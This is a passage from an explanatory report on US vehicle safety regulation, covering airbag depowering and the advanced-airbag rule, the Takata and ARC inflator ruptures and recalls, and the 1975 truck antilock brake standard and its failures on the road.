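The danger for adults was that a weaker bag might not hold back an unbelted person. In the tests, chest acceleration usually rose a little with the weaker bags. To estimate deaths from these results, the agency had to guess what share of real crashes resemble a barrier test, and its guesses ranged from 34 to 100 percent. So it forecast a wide range for unbelted passengers, whose deaths might rise by 2 to 16 percent. For unbelted drivers, who also have an energy-absorbing steering column in front of them, the rise would be at most 0.6 percent.

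NHTSA expected depowering to save 47 children over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles, along with most of the roughly 30 adults whom airbags would otherwise kill at close range. But it also expected the depowered airbags to save between 50 and 431 fewer teenagers and adults. Depowering would therefore produce a net gain in lives at the low end of that range, but at the high end several times as many people would die as would be saved.

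The Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings opposed the change, even though it campaigned for child safety. It argued that on-off switches and a higher threshold speed for inflation could save children without sacrificing any adults. NHTSA replied that carmakers were already free to raise the threshold and that depowering was faster for many models. This addressed timing, but the agency's only explanation for not also requiring a higher threshold was that a new requirement raised more complex issues than an added option and would have to wait for a later rule.

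NHTSA accepted that depowering airbags might do more harm than good overall. It thought that a safety device must not kill large numbers of children in crashes that everyone else walked away from, and that children deserved extra weight because they can't judge the risk for themselves, whereas an unbelted adult could buckle up. The agency also feared that the public might turn against airbags altogether, which would lead to far more deaths in the long run. Under Wiener's rule of subtracting the added risk from the reduction in risk, the worst forecasts would have ruled out depowering unless the possible public backlash counted for a great deal.

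### On-off switches

Since 1995 manufacturers had been allowed to install a switch to turn off the passenger airbag in vehicles without a usable back seat, mostly pickup trucks. In November 1997 NHTSA extended this option to vehicles already on the road. From January 1998, owners with a good reason, such as a very short driver or a child who needed medical monitoring in the front seat, could apply for permission to pay a dealer to install a switch. By August 2002 the agency knew of only 12,513 vehicles with one.

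A switch makes the same airbag suitable for a child and an adult, but only if someone remembers to set it correctly for every trip. Drivers of pickup trucks with switches did not always do so. In a survey from 2000 that Kahane cites, they had turned the airbag off for 86 percent of babies and 74 percent of children aged one to six, but only 47 percent of nine- and ten-year-olds, although the advice was to turn it off for everyone up to 12. They had also turned it off for about half of passengers aged 70 or over, who would have been safer with it on.

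### What happened to the death rate

Kahane's evaluation of the redesign covers crashes up to 2004. Airbags and parents' habits had changed at about the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the campaign's effect to the redesign. He therefore compared deaths in two ways. The table gives the number of children aged 12 or under killed by airbags in otherwise survivable crashes.

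| Calendar years | Type of vehicle | Child deaths | Vehicle-years | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | First-generation airbags | 65 | 73.3 million | 886.7 |
| 1998–2003 | First-generation airbags | 75 | 212.5 million | 353.0 |
| 1998–2003 | Sled-certified airbags | 15 | 243.5 million | 61.6 |

The first two rows cover the same kind of airbag in different years. The rate fell by 60 percent, and since the airbags had not changed, Kahane attributes the fall to behaviour, mainly parents moving children to the back seat. The last two rows cover different airbags in the same years, when all parents had heard the same warnings. The rate fell by 83 percent between those rows, which he attributes to design. Together, the two effects left about 7 percent of the original risk, because 40 percent remained after the first and 17 percent of that remained after the second.

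The comparison doesn't fully separate design from behaviour, because Kahane had to count registered vehicles. Nobody knows how many children rode in the front seat of each type. If people with newer cars were also more careful about where their children sat, some of the 83 percent is due to behaviour. Still, the two groups of parents would have to differ greatly to account for the whole gap of 353 to 62. The effect of design also includes changes other than depowering. Passenger airbags had been getting smaller and inflating farther from the seat throughout the 1990s, and about half had moved to inflators that used stored gas as well as propellant. Kahane suspects that such changes helped, because the improvement was almost twice what NHTSA had forecast.

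A second check used all deaths of front-seat children in frontal crashes, whatever the cause. The risk of death was 45 percent lower with sled-certified airbags, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 56 percent. This fits the first result reasonably well. First-generation airbags had caused 42 percent of these deaths, so preventing 83 percent of those airbag-caused deaths should have reduced total deaths by about 35 percent.

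The feared increase among adults either did not appear or was too small for the data to detect. The forecasts below cover people sitting in a normal position, while Kahane's results cover everyone aged 13 or over in those seats.

| Group | Forecast change in deaths | Change that Kahane found |
|---|---|---|
| Unbelted drivers | 0.04 to 0.6% more | 5% more |
| Belted drivers | 0.3 to 2.7% more | 5% fewer |
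| Unbelted front passengers | 1.9 to 15.6% more | 7% fewer |
| Belted front passengers | 0.3 to 1.6% fewer | 5% fewer |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant. Kahane concludes that the redesign preserved the benefits of airbags for adults, which is a fair summary but a little stronger than the numbers support. For drivers as a whole, his 95 percent confidence range runs from 5 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more. That range includes a rise of one or two percent, which would be well within the original forecast.

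Researchers funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had supported depowering, separately studied drivers killed in 2000–2002. They used only models whose basic design stayed the same from 1997 to 1999, which removes some of the other differences between old and new cars. In directly frontal crashes, drivers of cars, minivans and sport utility vehicles had an 11 percent lower risk of death after the switch to sled certification, but pickup drivers had a 35 percent higher risk. Both results were statistically significant. When the researchers included slightly angled frontal crashes, they found a modest overall benefit. The pickup result deserves to be taken seriously because nobody had predicted it and the group that found it had no reason to look for it. Kahane said it definitely needed a follow-up with more data.

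### The advanced airbag rule

Depowered airbags still inflated the same way for everybody. In June 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule that would improve protection for people of different sizes, belted and unbelted, while minimising the danger to children. The agency issued the rule in May 2000. The new standard used five dummies instead of one, representing an average man, a small woman of about 110 pounds, and children aged one, three and six.

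The rule let manufacturers choose how to protect children. One option was suppression, which keeps the airbag off when a child is in the seat. A sensor under the cushion might measure the passenger's weight, or the pattern of pressure, to tell a child from an adult. In the test, technicians put child dummies in child seats, and also sit, kneel, stand and lay them directly on the passenger seat. The airbag has to switch itself off. Another option was low-risk deployment, in which the airbag inflates gently enough not to injure someone right next to it. To test this, technicians place an unbelted child dummy against the dashboard, or the small-woman dummy against the steering wheel, and fire the airbag. Manufacturers could also propose a system that tracks a person's movement during the crash and holds the airbag back if the person gets too close, but by August 2006 none had put one on the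 market.

The corrected rule was still a performance standard, but its tests now covered the situations in which people had died. NHTSA estimated that suppression and low-risk deployment, if completely reliable, would have prevented 95 percent of the known airbag deaths in low-speed crashes. The tests did not cover children aged 7 to 12, because no suitable dummy existed. The rule applied to a growing share of each manufacturer's new vehicles from September 2003 and to all of them from September 2006. NHTSA extended the sled-test option until then.

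### The dispute over 25 and 30 mph

Almost everyone agreed that a real crash into a barrier should replace the sled test, but they disagreed about the crash speed for unbelted dummies. Public Citizen, Consumers Union and other consumer and safety groups wanted to return to 30 mph. The carmakers, the airbag suppliers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph.

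The first argument for testing at 30 mph instead of 25 was that about half of fatal crashes are more severe than a barrier crash at 30 mph. A car at 30 mph has 44 percent more kinetic energy than the same car at 25, so an airbag that only just passed the slower test might fail to protect a large man in a serious crash. NHTSA estimated that a 25 mph test could lead to 248 to 413 more deaths a year if every manufacturer only just met the standard. Most of the redesigned models had also passed at 30 mph, which weakened the claim that the higher speed would bring back the old, violent airbags.

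But those models had passed with an average-male dummy. The new rule added a small-female dummy with its seat all the way forward, and satisfying both tests was much harder. A manufacturer might, for example, use the first stage of a two-stage airbag for the woman and both stages for the man. The first stage would then have to be fast, because at 30 mph the bag must reach the woman very early. But the first stage also fires in minor crashes, when a child might be against the dashboard, so it should be as gentle as possible. In one 30 mph test of a Toyota Tacoma pickup, the small-female dummy's neck reading was nearly three times the limit. NHTSA had run only three such tests on light trucks with that dummy.

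The carmakers also insisted that they would not build airbags to the bare minimum. They had a good argument, because they had just spent two years under the much weaker sled test and most of their airbags could still pass the old test. The government's 35 mph star-rating tests gave them another reason to keep airbags strong. But two years of restraint under intense public scrutiny don't guarantee that a company will show the same restraint ten years later, when it is looking for savings.

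NHTSA first leaned toward a test speed of 25 mph, rising to 30 mph in the 2008 to 2010 model years. It eventually chose 25 mph with no date for an increase, reasoning that it should resolve the uncertainty in favour of the people whom airbags had been killing. It issued this part of the standard as an interim final rule, which takes effect like any other rule but remains open to revision. The agency promised to collect several years of crash data, keep running its own tests at 30 mph and report annually on how far cars exceeded the requirement. In 2006, when the advanced rule reached all new vehicles, the test speed was still 25 mph.

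In exchange, the rule made the test for belted people tougher. When both tests ran at the same speed, the unbelted one was harder to pass, so engineers designed the airbag for it and used the belted test only as a check. In September 2007 the rule began phasing in a 35 mph belted test for the average man, which made protecting people who wear belts a separate design goal. William Thomas Hollowell, a former NHTSA research director, writes that the agency made the same change for the small woman in August 2006.

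### Why the correction worked, and how long it took

NHTSA could correct the rule because its crash investigators knew who airbags were killing. A yearly total of road deaths would not have revealed the problem, since airbags were saving far more people than they killed. The remedy was also cheap and available. Carmakers could remove propellant from an existing inflator within a model year, and the agency had to change only a test because the standard didn't specify the inflator.

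The change was easier because more people wore seat belts, 61 percent by 1996 compared with 14 percent in 1983. That weakened the original reason for such forceful airbags, but it didn't change the law. NHTSA noted that it could not have dropped the unbelted test on its own, even if doing so would have saved lives. It also helped that most of the organisations involved wanted the same thing. The industry itself asked for the sled test, and the agency adopted it seven months after the first petition.

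The correction was much slower when measured from the first confirmed death, in 1991. The sled test came six years after that death, and advanced airbags were not in every new vehicle until September 2006, 15 years after it. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles from the 2004 model year or later. The three deaths that NHTSA confirmed in 2007 and 2008 happened in older vehicles, which the changes to the standard could not affect.

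## Takata airbag inflators that exploded with age

First-generation airbags killed people while working as designed, but the airbags Takata began selling around 2000 had a fault. Over years, heat and damp damaged the propellant inside the inflator. When a crash set off the airbag, the inflator's metal canister could burst and throw fragments at the person in the seat. By December 2026 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and listed at least 400 alleged injuries, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). The American recalls covered about 67 million Takata airbags.

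### How an inflator works

When a car's sensors detect a serious enough crash, they send a current to the inflator, where it fires a small charge. The charge lights a booster propellant, which lights the main propellant. Hot gas builds up in the canister, breaks the foil over its vents and fills the bag, all within about 50 milliseconds of impact. This description comes from HRB Research, the firm of Harold Blomquist, a propellant chemist NHTSA hired to investigate the ruptures.

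In a normal Takata inflator, the canister has to withstand gas pressure of 35 to 57 megapascals, or roughly 350 to 570 times atmospheric pressure. Above about 90 megapascals, the steel is liable to burst.

The pressure depends on a balance between the gas that the propellant produces and the gas that the vents let out. Propellant burns only at its surface, and it burns faster under pressure. A standard approximation from rocket engineering combines these effects:

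P is proportional to (A ÷ V)^(1 ÷ (1 − n))

P is the pressure, A is the area of the burning surface, V is the area of the vents, and n measures how strongly pressure speeds up the burning. If n were 0.5, the pressure would rise with the square of the burning area, so a 40 percent increase in area would raise it from 50 megapascals to 98. Ammonium nitrate propellants have a relatively high n, so their pressure is especially sensitive to changes in burning area. Shrinking the vents has a similar effect. When Orbital ATK, an aerospace company working for General Motors (GM), blocked half the vents on two types of Takata inflator, the pressure in both rose above 100 megapascals.

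### Why Takata chose ammonium nitrate

Early airbags used sodium azide as a propellant. Around 1995 Takata replaced it with one that was about 20 percent more efficient at producing gas, and in 2000 it gained a further 30 percent by switching to a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. Inflators could now be smaller and lighter. They were also cheaper and gave off fumes that were less toxic, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. Less toxic fumes could mean fewer chemical burns and breathing problems, so the change could also benefit passengers.

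Ammonium nitrate is a common ingredient of fertilisers and explosives, and its drawbacks were well known. At about 32 °C its crystals change structure, and their volume changes by more than 3 percent, so a pressed tablet would fall apart after enough hot days and cool nights. Takata prevented this by adding 10 percent potassium nitrate, which keeps the crystals in one form at the temperatures a car normally reaches. The mixture, called phase-stabilised ammonium nitrate, still absorbs water, and ammonium nitrate is more sensitive to moisture than most other propellants.

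### From damp air to an explosion

Takata's engineers and NHTSA's expert explained the ruptures in much the same way. The process begins when damp air gets into the inflator through its seals, which are never perfect. When a car cools in the evening, the pressure inside the inflator drops and draws in a tiny amount of air. Water vapour also diffuses through the seals whenever the air outside is damper than the air inside.

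HRB Research emphasises the daily pressure change. In a technical report on the cause, Takata (2016) instead blames diffusion. The company tested the two processes separately on new seals and found that diffusion let in water much faster, while the pressure cycles tended to dry the propellant out. This result was convenient for Takata, because the industry's standard helium leak test does not detect diffusion, but it came from a direct comparison.

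Most of the water goes into the booster propellant at first. Above roughly 50 to 65 °C it moves into the main propellant, and it returns when the inflator cools. Not all cars in the same climate get that hot inside, which may be why the same type of inflator ruptured far more often in some models than in others.

Over thousands of these cycles, the main propellant's smallest crystals migrate onto larger ones, leaving gaps that slowly grow into pores and cracks. The same process forms ice crystals on old ice cream. In the propellant it requires very little water; samples from old inflators contained only 0.05 to 0.3 percent by weight.

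When a crash fires the inflator, the propellant burns inside the pores as well as on its outer surface. It produces gas faster than the vents can release it, and the rising pressure makes the propellant burn even faster. The canister bursts and sends pieces of steel through the airbag into the car.

The damage is hard to spot before an inflator ruptures. Passenger inflators contain discs of propellant called wafers, which swell with age. Takata compared the wafers' diameter with the peak pressure when an inflator fired. As the wafers grew, the pressure stayed normal and even fell slightly, then rose sharply past a certain size. In one much-studied design, a new wafer was 28.6 mm across, and ruptures became more likely at about 29.2 mm. Excluding inflators with manufacturing faults, the youngest to rupture had spent about seven years in a car, and most had spent ten or more.

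The old propellant had hardly changed chemically. The Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology in Germany, working for Takata, measured 4,321 joules per gram in new propellant and 4,322 in samples from 20 old inflators. Takata concluded that the basic formulation was sound, but that was too favorable a judgment because the propellant turns porous in a hot, damp car.

### Tests that missed the fault

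Takata called the problem "unanticipated" and said that the industry's standard tests could not have found it. The second claim is well supported. SAE/USCAR-24, a voluntary standard for inflators, forbids ruptures and requires propellant to keep its strength after simulated heat and humidity. It also calls for extra checks on ammonium nitrate but leaves the details to the carmaker's engineer. But one run of a typical humidity test moved only about a fortieth as much water into an inflator as Takata found in old ones. Adding much more water didn't help, because it caused failures that never happened in real cars.

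Even testing old inflators could easily miss the problem. By May 2016 Takata had test-fired about 245,000 inflators taken from cars on the road, and 660 of them (0.27 percent) had ruptured. At that rate, a laboratory that fired 100 inflators would have a 76 percent chance of seeing no rupture. The rate varied widely. It was 0.58 percent in the most humid of Takata's four climate zones, ten times the rate in the next zone, and about 5 percent in the worst combinations of inflator and car. Nearly all the inflators in the sample were more than eight years old, so these figures don't apply to the whole fleet.

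The fault was probably foreseeable. TRW, a competitor, had also begun shipping inflators with phase-stabilised ammonium nitrate by 2000. TRW limited leaks to a hundredth of the rate that Takata allowed, mixed a water-repellent binder into the propellant and kept water out of the manufacturing process. The inflators' vents also opened wider as the pressure rose, so that propellant burning too fast would not burst the canister. After about 20 years, HRB Research knew of no ruptures. Blomquist had worked on that inflator at TRW and was not a neutral judge, but a single known rupture would have disproved the claim.

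### What the airbag mandate contributed

American law required vehicles to have airbags and pass a crash test, but it did not require Takata's propellant, ammonium nitrate. Takata adopted it about two years after airbags became compulsory in all new cars and light trucks. The certification test used new vehicles, so it did not check how inflators aged. The ageing tests that Takata and HRB Research discuss came from the industry. Federal law dealt with old inflators mainly through recalls, which begin after someone has found a defect.

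The mandate guaranteed a market for airbags, and carmakers got no credit in certification for buying better-sealed inflators. Only a few suppliers served that market. Takata was one of the three largest in the world, along with TRW and Sweden's Autoliv, and it sold to competing carmakers, so its choice of propellant put the same fault into cars from 19 manufacturers. A buyer who avoided Honda because of the early recalls could easily have bought a Toyota, a BMW or a Ford with a Takata inflator.

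The mandate can't fully explain how many cars had faulty Takata inflators. Carmakers were already using airbags to sell cars before Congress required them, and would probably have bought large numbers anyway. Carmakers recalled more than 100 million Takata inflators worldwide, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024), so roughly a third were outside the United States. The American rule probably increased the number of cars with the fault, but no one has measured by how much.

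### What Takata concealed

In 2003 a Takata inflator ruptured in a BMW in Switzerland, and in 2004 another ruptured in a Honda in Alabama. Takata concluded the Swiss inflator had contained too much propellant. Honda said Takata had called the Alabama rupture an anomaly.

Two former employees later told the New York Times that Takata secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards after the Alabama case. They said that two of the inflators cracked and engineers began designing a fix, but executives stopped the work and ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata told the Senate committee that it had tested no scrapyard airbags in 2004. The committee's staff also found internal emails suggesting that the company had halted global safety audits to save money.

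In January 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that Takata had agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud for giving carmakers false test data about its inflators, and the company entered the plea the next month. It agreed to pay $1 billion, made up of $850 million for carmakers, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million criminal fine. Prosecutors also charged three former executives. The plea concerned reports Takata had sent to its customers, so it did not settle the dispute about the scrapyard tests.

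If Takata had reported its test results honestly, it might have lost some contracts, and fewer cars would then have had its inflators. But the inflators could still have passed the standard ageing tests and failed ten years later, because those tests let in too little water to show how the propellant aged. TRW's record suggests that a more careful manufacturer using the same ingredient could have avoided the failures.

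### From 3,940 cars to 67 million airbags

The first recall, in November 2008, covered 3,940 Hondas. It came more than a year after Takata told Honda what it thought was wrong with inflators made over a few weeks in 2000. The recall total then rose for more than a decade, according to figures from the Senate report and NHTSA.

| Date | Total recalled in the United States |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | 3,940 vehicles |
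| July 2009 | about 440,000 vehicles |
| December 2014 | more than 11 million vehicles |
| May 2015 | more than 33 million inflators |
| 2018 | about 50 million inflators |
| 2020 | about 61 million inflators |
| February 2021 | about 67 million inflators |

The early recalls were small because Takata kept finding real mistakes in its factories. One press had made propellant that wasn't dense enough. At a plant in Washington State, an operator had turned off the function that rejected badly pressed propellant, and a plant in Mexico may have exposed some propellant to moisture. Each discovery seemed to explain the latest ruptures, so each recall covered only the batches involved. Shrapnel apparently killed two drivers in 2009. In November of that year, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing and scope of the Honda recalls, and it closed the inquiry six months later after finding them appropriate.

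Poor records made the recalls less precise. In 2011 Honda recalled 833,277 vehicles because it could not account for about 2,400 replacement inflators. Three years later Takata admitted that it could not always tell which batch of propellant was in a particular inflator.

By June 2014, some inflators from outside the suspect batches had ruptured, all of them in Florida and Puerto Rico. That month NHTSA opened a new investigation and asked for recalls in the most humid places. Takata agreed to regional recalls in Florida, Puerto Rico, Hawaii and the Virgin Islands, but insisted there was no evidence of a particular defect. While parts were scarce, it made sense to concentrate on those places because inflators ruptured much more often there. But cars move between states, and the risk elsewhere was lower but not zero.

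In November 2014, after a rupture outside the regional recall area, NHTSA demanded a national recall of certain driver-side inflators. Takata refused. The following February, the agency began fining it $14,000 a day for failing to answer questions fully, although Takata said it had handed over almost 2.5 million pages. In May 2015, the company acknowledged a defect and signed a consent order, a binding settlement that required it to cooperate with the agency. NHTSA secured the national recall even though investigators had still not established a definitive cause, according to *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015).

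### Priority groups and temporary replacements

No one could immediately replace the more than 33 million defective inflators. Takata was making hundreds of thousands of replacements a month in mid-2015, and even at half a million a month, replacing them all would have taken more than five years. Carmakers' reliance on so few suppliers had spread the fault widely, and it also slowed the repairs. NHTSA urged carmakers to find other manufacturers to make replacements.

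In November 2015 the agency ordered carmakers to repair the riskiest cars first. It sorted vehicles into priority groups, putting older cars in hot, humid places ahead of newer ones in cool, dry places. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) gives the projected time before an inflator might become unsafe:

| Zone | Climate | Years until propellant may become unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | High humidity and large temperature swings | 6 to 9 |
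| B | Moderate | 10 to 15 |
| C | Lower humidity and smaller swings | 15 to 20 |

An amended consent order in May 2016 was based on these projections. It required Takata to declare defective, in stages by the end of 2019, every frontal ammonium nitrate inflator without a drying agent, including those that were still safe.

Some of the replacements were new Takata inflators of the same kind, which NHTSA called "like-for-like" and treated as an interim remedy. This was reasonable in the short term, since a new inflator should last at least six years even in Florida, and the old one might rupture in the next crash. But owners had to bring their cars back for another repair, and many had not come in for the first. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) said that the last of these replacements would be under recall by the end of January 2020.

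Disconnecting the airbags until safe parts arrived would probably have killed more people than leaving them connected. If cars with recalled Takata inflators accounted for only a tenth of the 2,790 lives that frontal airbags saved in 2017, disconnecting those airbags would have caused 279 more deaths in one year, ten times as many as the inflators are confirmed to have caused in the United States since 2009. The result could be different for the few models with the highest rupture rates.

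The repairs fell behind schedule anyway. Twelve carmakers had vehicles in the three highest-priority groups, and none met the deadline of 31 December 2017. Automotive Fleet reported that about 6.2 million of those 19.5 million airbags were probably still in use in June 2018.

### GM's case for an exemption

US law exempts a carmaker from a recall if it persuades NHTSA that a defect has no real effect on safety. In November 2016, GM applied for this exemption for its large pickups and SUVs. It argued that thinner propellant wafers, heat-absorbing windows and roomy cabins protected the inflators, and backed the argument with more than 30 tests and analyses. One study suggested that the inflators were unlikely to rupture for at least 30 years.

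HRB Research found a problem with GM's main comparison. GM's inflators ruptured less often than the design it compared them with, but most of the comparison inflators had come from cars where they got about 8 °C hotter. When Orbital ATK aged both kinds in the laboratory at the same temperature, their wafers swelled by similar amounts. Scans of GM's own inflators also showed a wafer 29.36 mm across, larger than the size at which ruptures had become more likely in the comparison design. The threshold may be different for a thinner wafer, so this did not prove that GM's inflators were about to fail, but it made a forecast of 30 safe years hard to rely on.

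NHTSA rejected GM's petition in November 2020, four years after the company first applied, and GM had to repair about 5.9 million vehicles. If the agency had waited for ruptures on the road to settle the matter, any evidence would have come from injured drivers.

### Inflators with a drying agent

Takata's later inflators contained a desiccant, which absorbs moisture before it can damage the propellant. Under the 2016 order, the company had to prove by the end of 2019 that these inflators were safe or recall them too. This reversed the usual burden of proof, because NHTSA normally has to show that a product is defective.

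The desiccant did not end the problem. Volkswagen agreed to recall some of these inflators in 2020, and in January 2021 NHTSA refused to exempt about 2.7 million Fords and 5,800 Mazdas from recall. In November 2026 Honda recalled another 810,592 vehicles from model years 2012 and 2013. EconoTimes' *Honda Recalls 810,592 U.S. Vehicles in Takata Inflator Action* (2026) reports that their inflators had a desiccant, and that Honda's long-term monitoring had found signs of propellant damage in hot, humid regions. None of these inflators was known to have ruptured. Toyota recalled 314,029 American vehicles at about the same time. Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* reports that monitoring also prompted this recall and that Toyota knew of no ruptures in those vehicles.

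In 2008 carmakers learned about faulty inflators from injured customers. By 2026 they were removing inflators from ageing cars and testing them, which let them act before customers were injured. But parts were still a problem. ABC News' *Honda recalling more than 810,000 vehicles due to airbag inflator issue* (2026) reports that Honda planned to send owners a warning in December and a second letter when the final repair was available.

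### Cars that nobody has repaired

In 2026 more than 4.8 million American vehicles still needed a Takata repair, down from 6 million two years earlier. Dealership Guy's *nearly 5 million vehicles need takata airbags replaced* takes these figures from CARFAX, a company that sells vehicle histories. At that pace, repairs would finish in about 2034, though owners will scrap many of the cars before then. The inflators in the unrepaired cars become more dangerous as they age.

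Recalls work badly for old cars, partly because a carmaker often loses track of a car once its first owner sells it. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata's victims, asked officials in 56 states and territories to make the repair a condition of renewing a registration, passing an inspection or transferring ownership. No state was known to have adopted the idea. Such a requirement would reach later owners whom recall letters miss, but it could leave someone without a car they need for work if the dealer has no parts. Manufacturers have told owners of the most dangerous cars to stop driving them.

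Even the number of deaths took years to establish. NHTSA confirmed the 28th death in September 2024, after Honda gave it new information about a driver who died in Alabama in 2018.

### ARC inflators

Inflators from ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company, have also burst, apparently for a different reason. In September 2023, after counting seven ruptures in the United States, NHTSA made an initial decision that about 52 million inflators of ARC's design were defective, including some built by another supplier, Delphi. The suspected cause is welding debris, which can block the vent when the inflator fires. This raises the pressure by reducing the vent area, while the propellant's burning surface stays the same.

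Such a fault would be present from manufacture, so repairing the oldest cars first would not help as it did with Takata. It would also be extremely rare, and ARC objected that a handful of ruptures did not show a defect in tens of millions of inflators. Most airbags never inflate, so the risk in a crash is higher than seven in 52 million, but nobody has found a way to identify the few dangerous inflators without replacing all of them. NHTSA revised its count to about 51 million inflators in the summer of 2024 and had not made a final decision by the end of that year.

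## Antilock brakes required on trucks in 1975

The antilock brakes that American truck makers began fitting in 1975 failed much sooner than Takata's inflators, which generally took years to become dangerous. Some of the brakes did not work when the truck reached its owner. Makers fitted them to comply with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 121, which covered trucks, buses and trailers with air brakes. In 1978 a federal appeals court threw out the part of the standard that had made them necessary, because NHTSA had done too little to find out whether they worked on the road. The agency required antilock brakes again in the 1990s, after trying them for two years in working fleets.

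### Long stops and jackknifes

In the early 1970s a heavy truck needed about 50 percent more road than a car to stop from 60 mph. Claude Brinegar, the Secretary of Transportation, gave President Ford that figure in a December 1974 memo. He added that accidents involving large trucks killed about 6,000 people a year and injured 150,000, mostly people in cars. Mike Duval, a White House aide, forwarded the memo with his own recommendation in *Truck Brake Regulations* (1974).

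Hard braking could also send a truck out of control. A locked wheel slides and loses its sideways grip. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the tractor can jackknife, spinning until it hits its own trailer. If the trailer's wheels lock, the trailer can swing into the next lane. Trucks are especially prone to wheel lockup, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011), because engineers size the brakes for a full load. Those brakes are too strong for an empty truck and easily lock its wheels.

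Standard 121 dealt with both problems. It set a maximum stopping distance from 60 mph. Its other main requirements, according to an NHTSA letter from the period, were that the truck stay inside a 12-foot lane, loaded or empty, on wet and dry surfaces, and that its wheels not lock above 10 mph.

### A rule that named no device

The rule was written as a performance standard, and NHTSA maintained that it did not require antilock brakes. But the required stopping distances were far shorter than many trucks could manage, so makers needed stronger brakes, particularly on the front axle. Stronger brakes lock wheels more easily, and the rule prohibited locking. Most manufacturers told NHTSA that they could meet both requirements only with an antilock unit, a small computer on each axle that sensed when a wheel was about to lock and briefly released its brake. The Ninth Circuit agreed with them "as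 a practical matter and beyond doubt" in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), which struck down these requirements.

International Harvester said the change required it to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Witnesses put the cost of the antilock system alone at $1,200 to $1,500 per truck.

NHTSA kept relaxing the stopping distance. The effect on the brakes follows from a standard formula:

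average deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

At 60 mph, or 88 feet per second, the successive limits work out as follows.

| Date | Limit from 60 mph | Average deceleration | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1970 | 217 feet | 0.55 g | Original proposal |
| February 1971 | 245 feet | 0.49 g | Better estimate of the test surface's grip |
| May 1974 | 258 feet | 0.47 g | Variation between mass-produced trucks |
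| 1975 | 277 feet | 0.43 g | To let makers weaken the front brakes |
| March 1976 | 293 feet | 0.41 g | Poor handling in some of the new trucks |

These distances come from the court's opinion. NHTSA's own history, in *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), gives 216 feet as the first limit and 245 feet as the limit still in place when the rule took effect. By either account, the final version required about a quarter less braking than the first.

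Some trucks had met the early limits easily, but mass production caused problems. General Motors reported that stopping distances could differ by as much as 20 percent among similar trucks, and every truck had to comply. If the worst truck needs 20 percent more distance than the best and must stop in 245 feet, the best will stop in about 204 feet, with much stronger brakes than NHTSA intended. The agency acknowledged in 1975 that this was happening.

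Uncertainty about the test track's grip added to the overdesign. NHTSA specified the surface by its "skid number", a measure of grip, but the measurement relied on a tire that nobody made any more, and a surface's grip changed with time and use. Manufacturers who wanted to be sure of passing the government's test therefore had to run their own tests on a slicker surface than the rule specified.

### The decision not to wait

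NHTSA had first planned for the standard to take effect in January 1972. After several postponements, it set the dates at 1 January 1975 for trailers and 1 March for trucks and buses. By then it had received clear warnings, including one from General Motors in November 1973 that a failed antilock unit might cause "complete loss of vehicle control".

In December 1974 the government considered delaying the standard again. Brinegar advised against it, telling Ford that the technology was "sound and reliable" and that the standard would eventually cut the cost of truck accidents by 20 to 30 percent. He also reported that suppliers had invested about $250 million and hired 3,000 to 4,000 people to make the parts. One supplier, Kelsey-Hayes, estimated that an indefinite delay would cost it $20 million on antilock systems alone. Another, Wagner Electric, threatened to sue. Chrysler had cleared out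 its old parts and could build only trucks that met the new standard.

Duval expected technical problems but thought that even a delay of two or three years would do harm with no offsetting benefit. Most truck makers wanted the rule cancelled or put off indefinitely, though General Motors suggested three and a half years. The suppliers could fairly complain that they had spent the money because the government told them to. But their investment was not evidence that the units would work, and it had made the rule hard to postpone before any truck had to comply. This resembled the lock-in Collingridge described, except that it came before the device was in general use.

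Brinegar's successor, William Coleman, defended the decision to a senator in 1975. He listed the financial and employment commitments among the important factors. He also said NHTSA would keep monitoring the standard to find changes that would lower costs without reducing safety.

### Failures on the road

Complaints soon came in about wiring, relay valves and warning lights. Radio signals could disrupt the electronics and make the brakes fail without warning. Nobody had anticipated this problem, and it was still occurring a year after the rule took effect. Citizens' band radios, which many truckers used, were not the cause. Some warning lights stayed off when the antilock system had failed. Others flashed constantly, and drivers or fleet managers sometimes disconnected them. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock units on its new buses when they arrived.

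Fleets that checked their vehicles found that about half or more of the units were not working. The Ninth Circuit cited three checks:

- General Motors found 59 percent of units inoperative. The court's reference is to a letter of April 1974, almost a year before trucks had to comply.
- Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, told an October 1975 hearing that 65 percent of the antilock devices had malfunctioned in a spot check of its trailers.
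- The same company surveyed its trailers again in March 1976, at the request of a congressional subcommittee, and found malfunctions in 48 percent.

The court conceded that these percentages represented quite a small number of vehicles. They came from spot checks by companies, one of which belonged to an industry that was fighting the rule. Even so, three results between 48 and 65 percent are hard to reconcile with NHTSA's 1974 statement that antilock units failed about as often as other truck equipment. After the October hearing, the agency suspended the standard for buses for a year, citing "a pattern of erratic behavior", but left it in force for trucks.

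A failed antilock unit could leave a driver worse off than before the change, because the makers had also fitted powerful front brakes and relied on the unit to keep them from locking the front wheels. If the unit failed, a driver who braked hard in an emergency could lose the ability to steer. Had the rest of the truck stayed the same, the failure would have left the driver no worse off. The stronger front brakes could also pull the truck to one side if they were out of adjustment, a problem that was worse in trucks without power steering. The danger was greatest in short, tall trucks. The warning light was also unreliable, so the driver might not know that anything was wrong until an emergency.

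### *PACCAR v. NHTSA*

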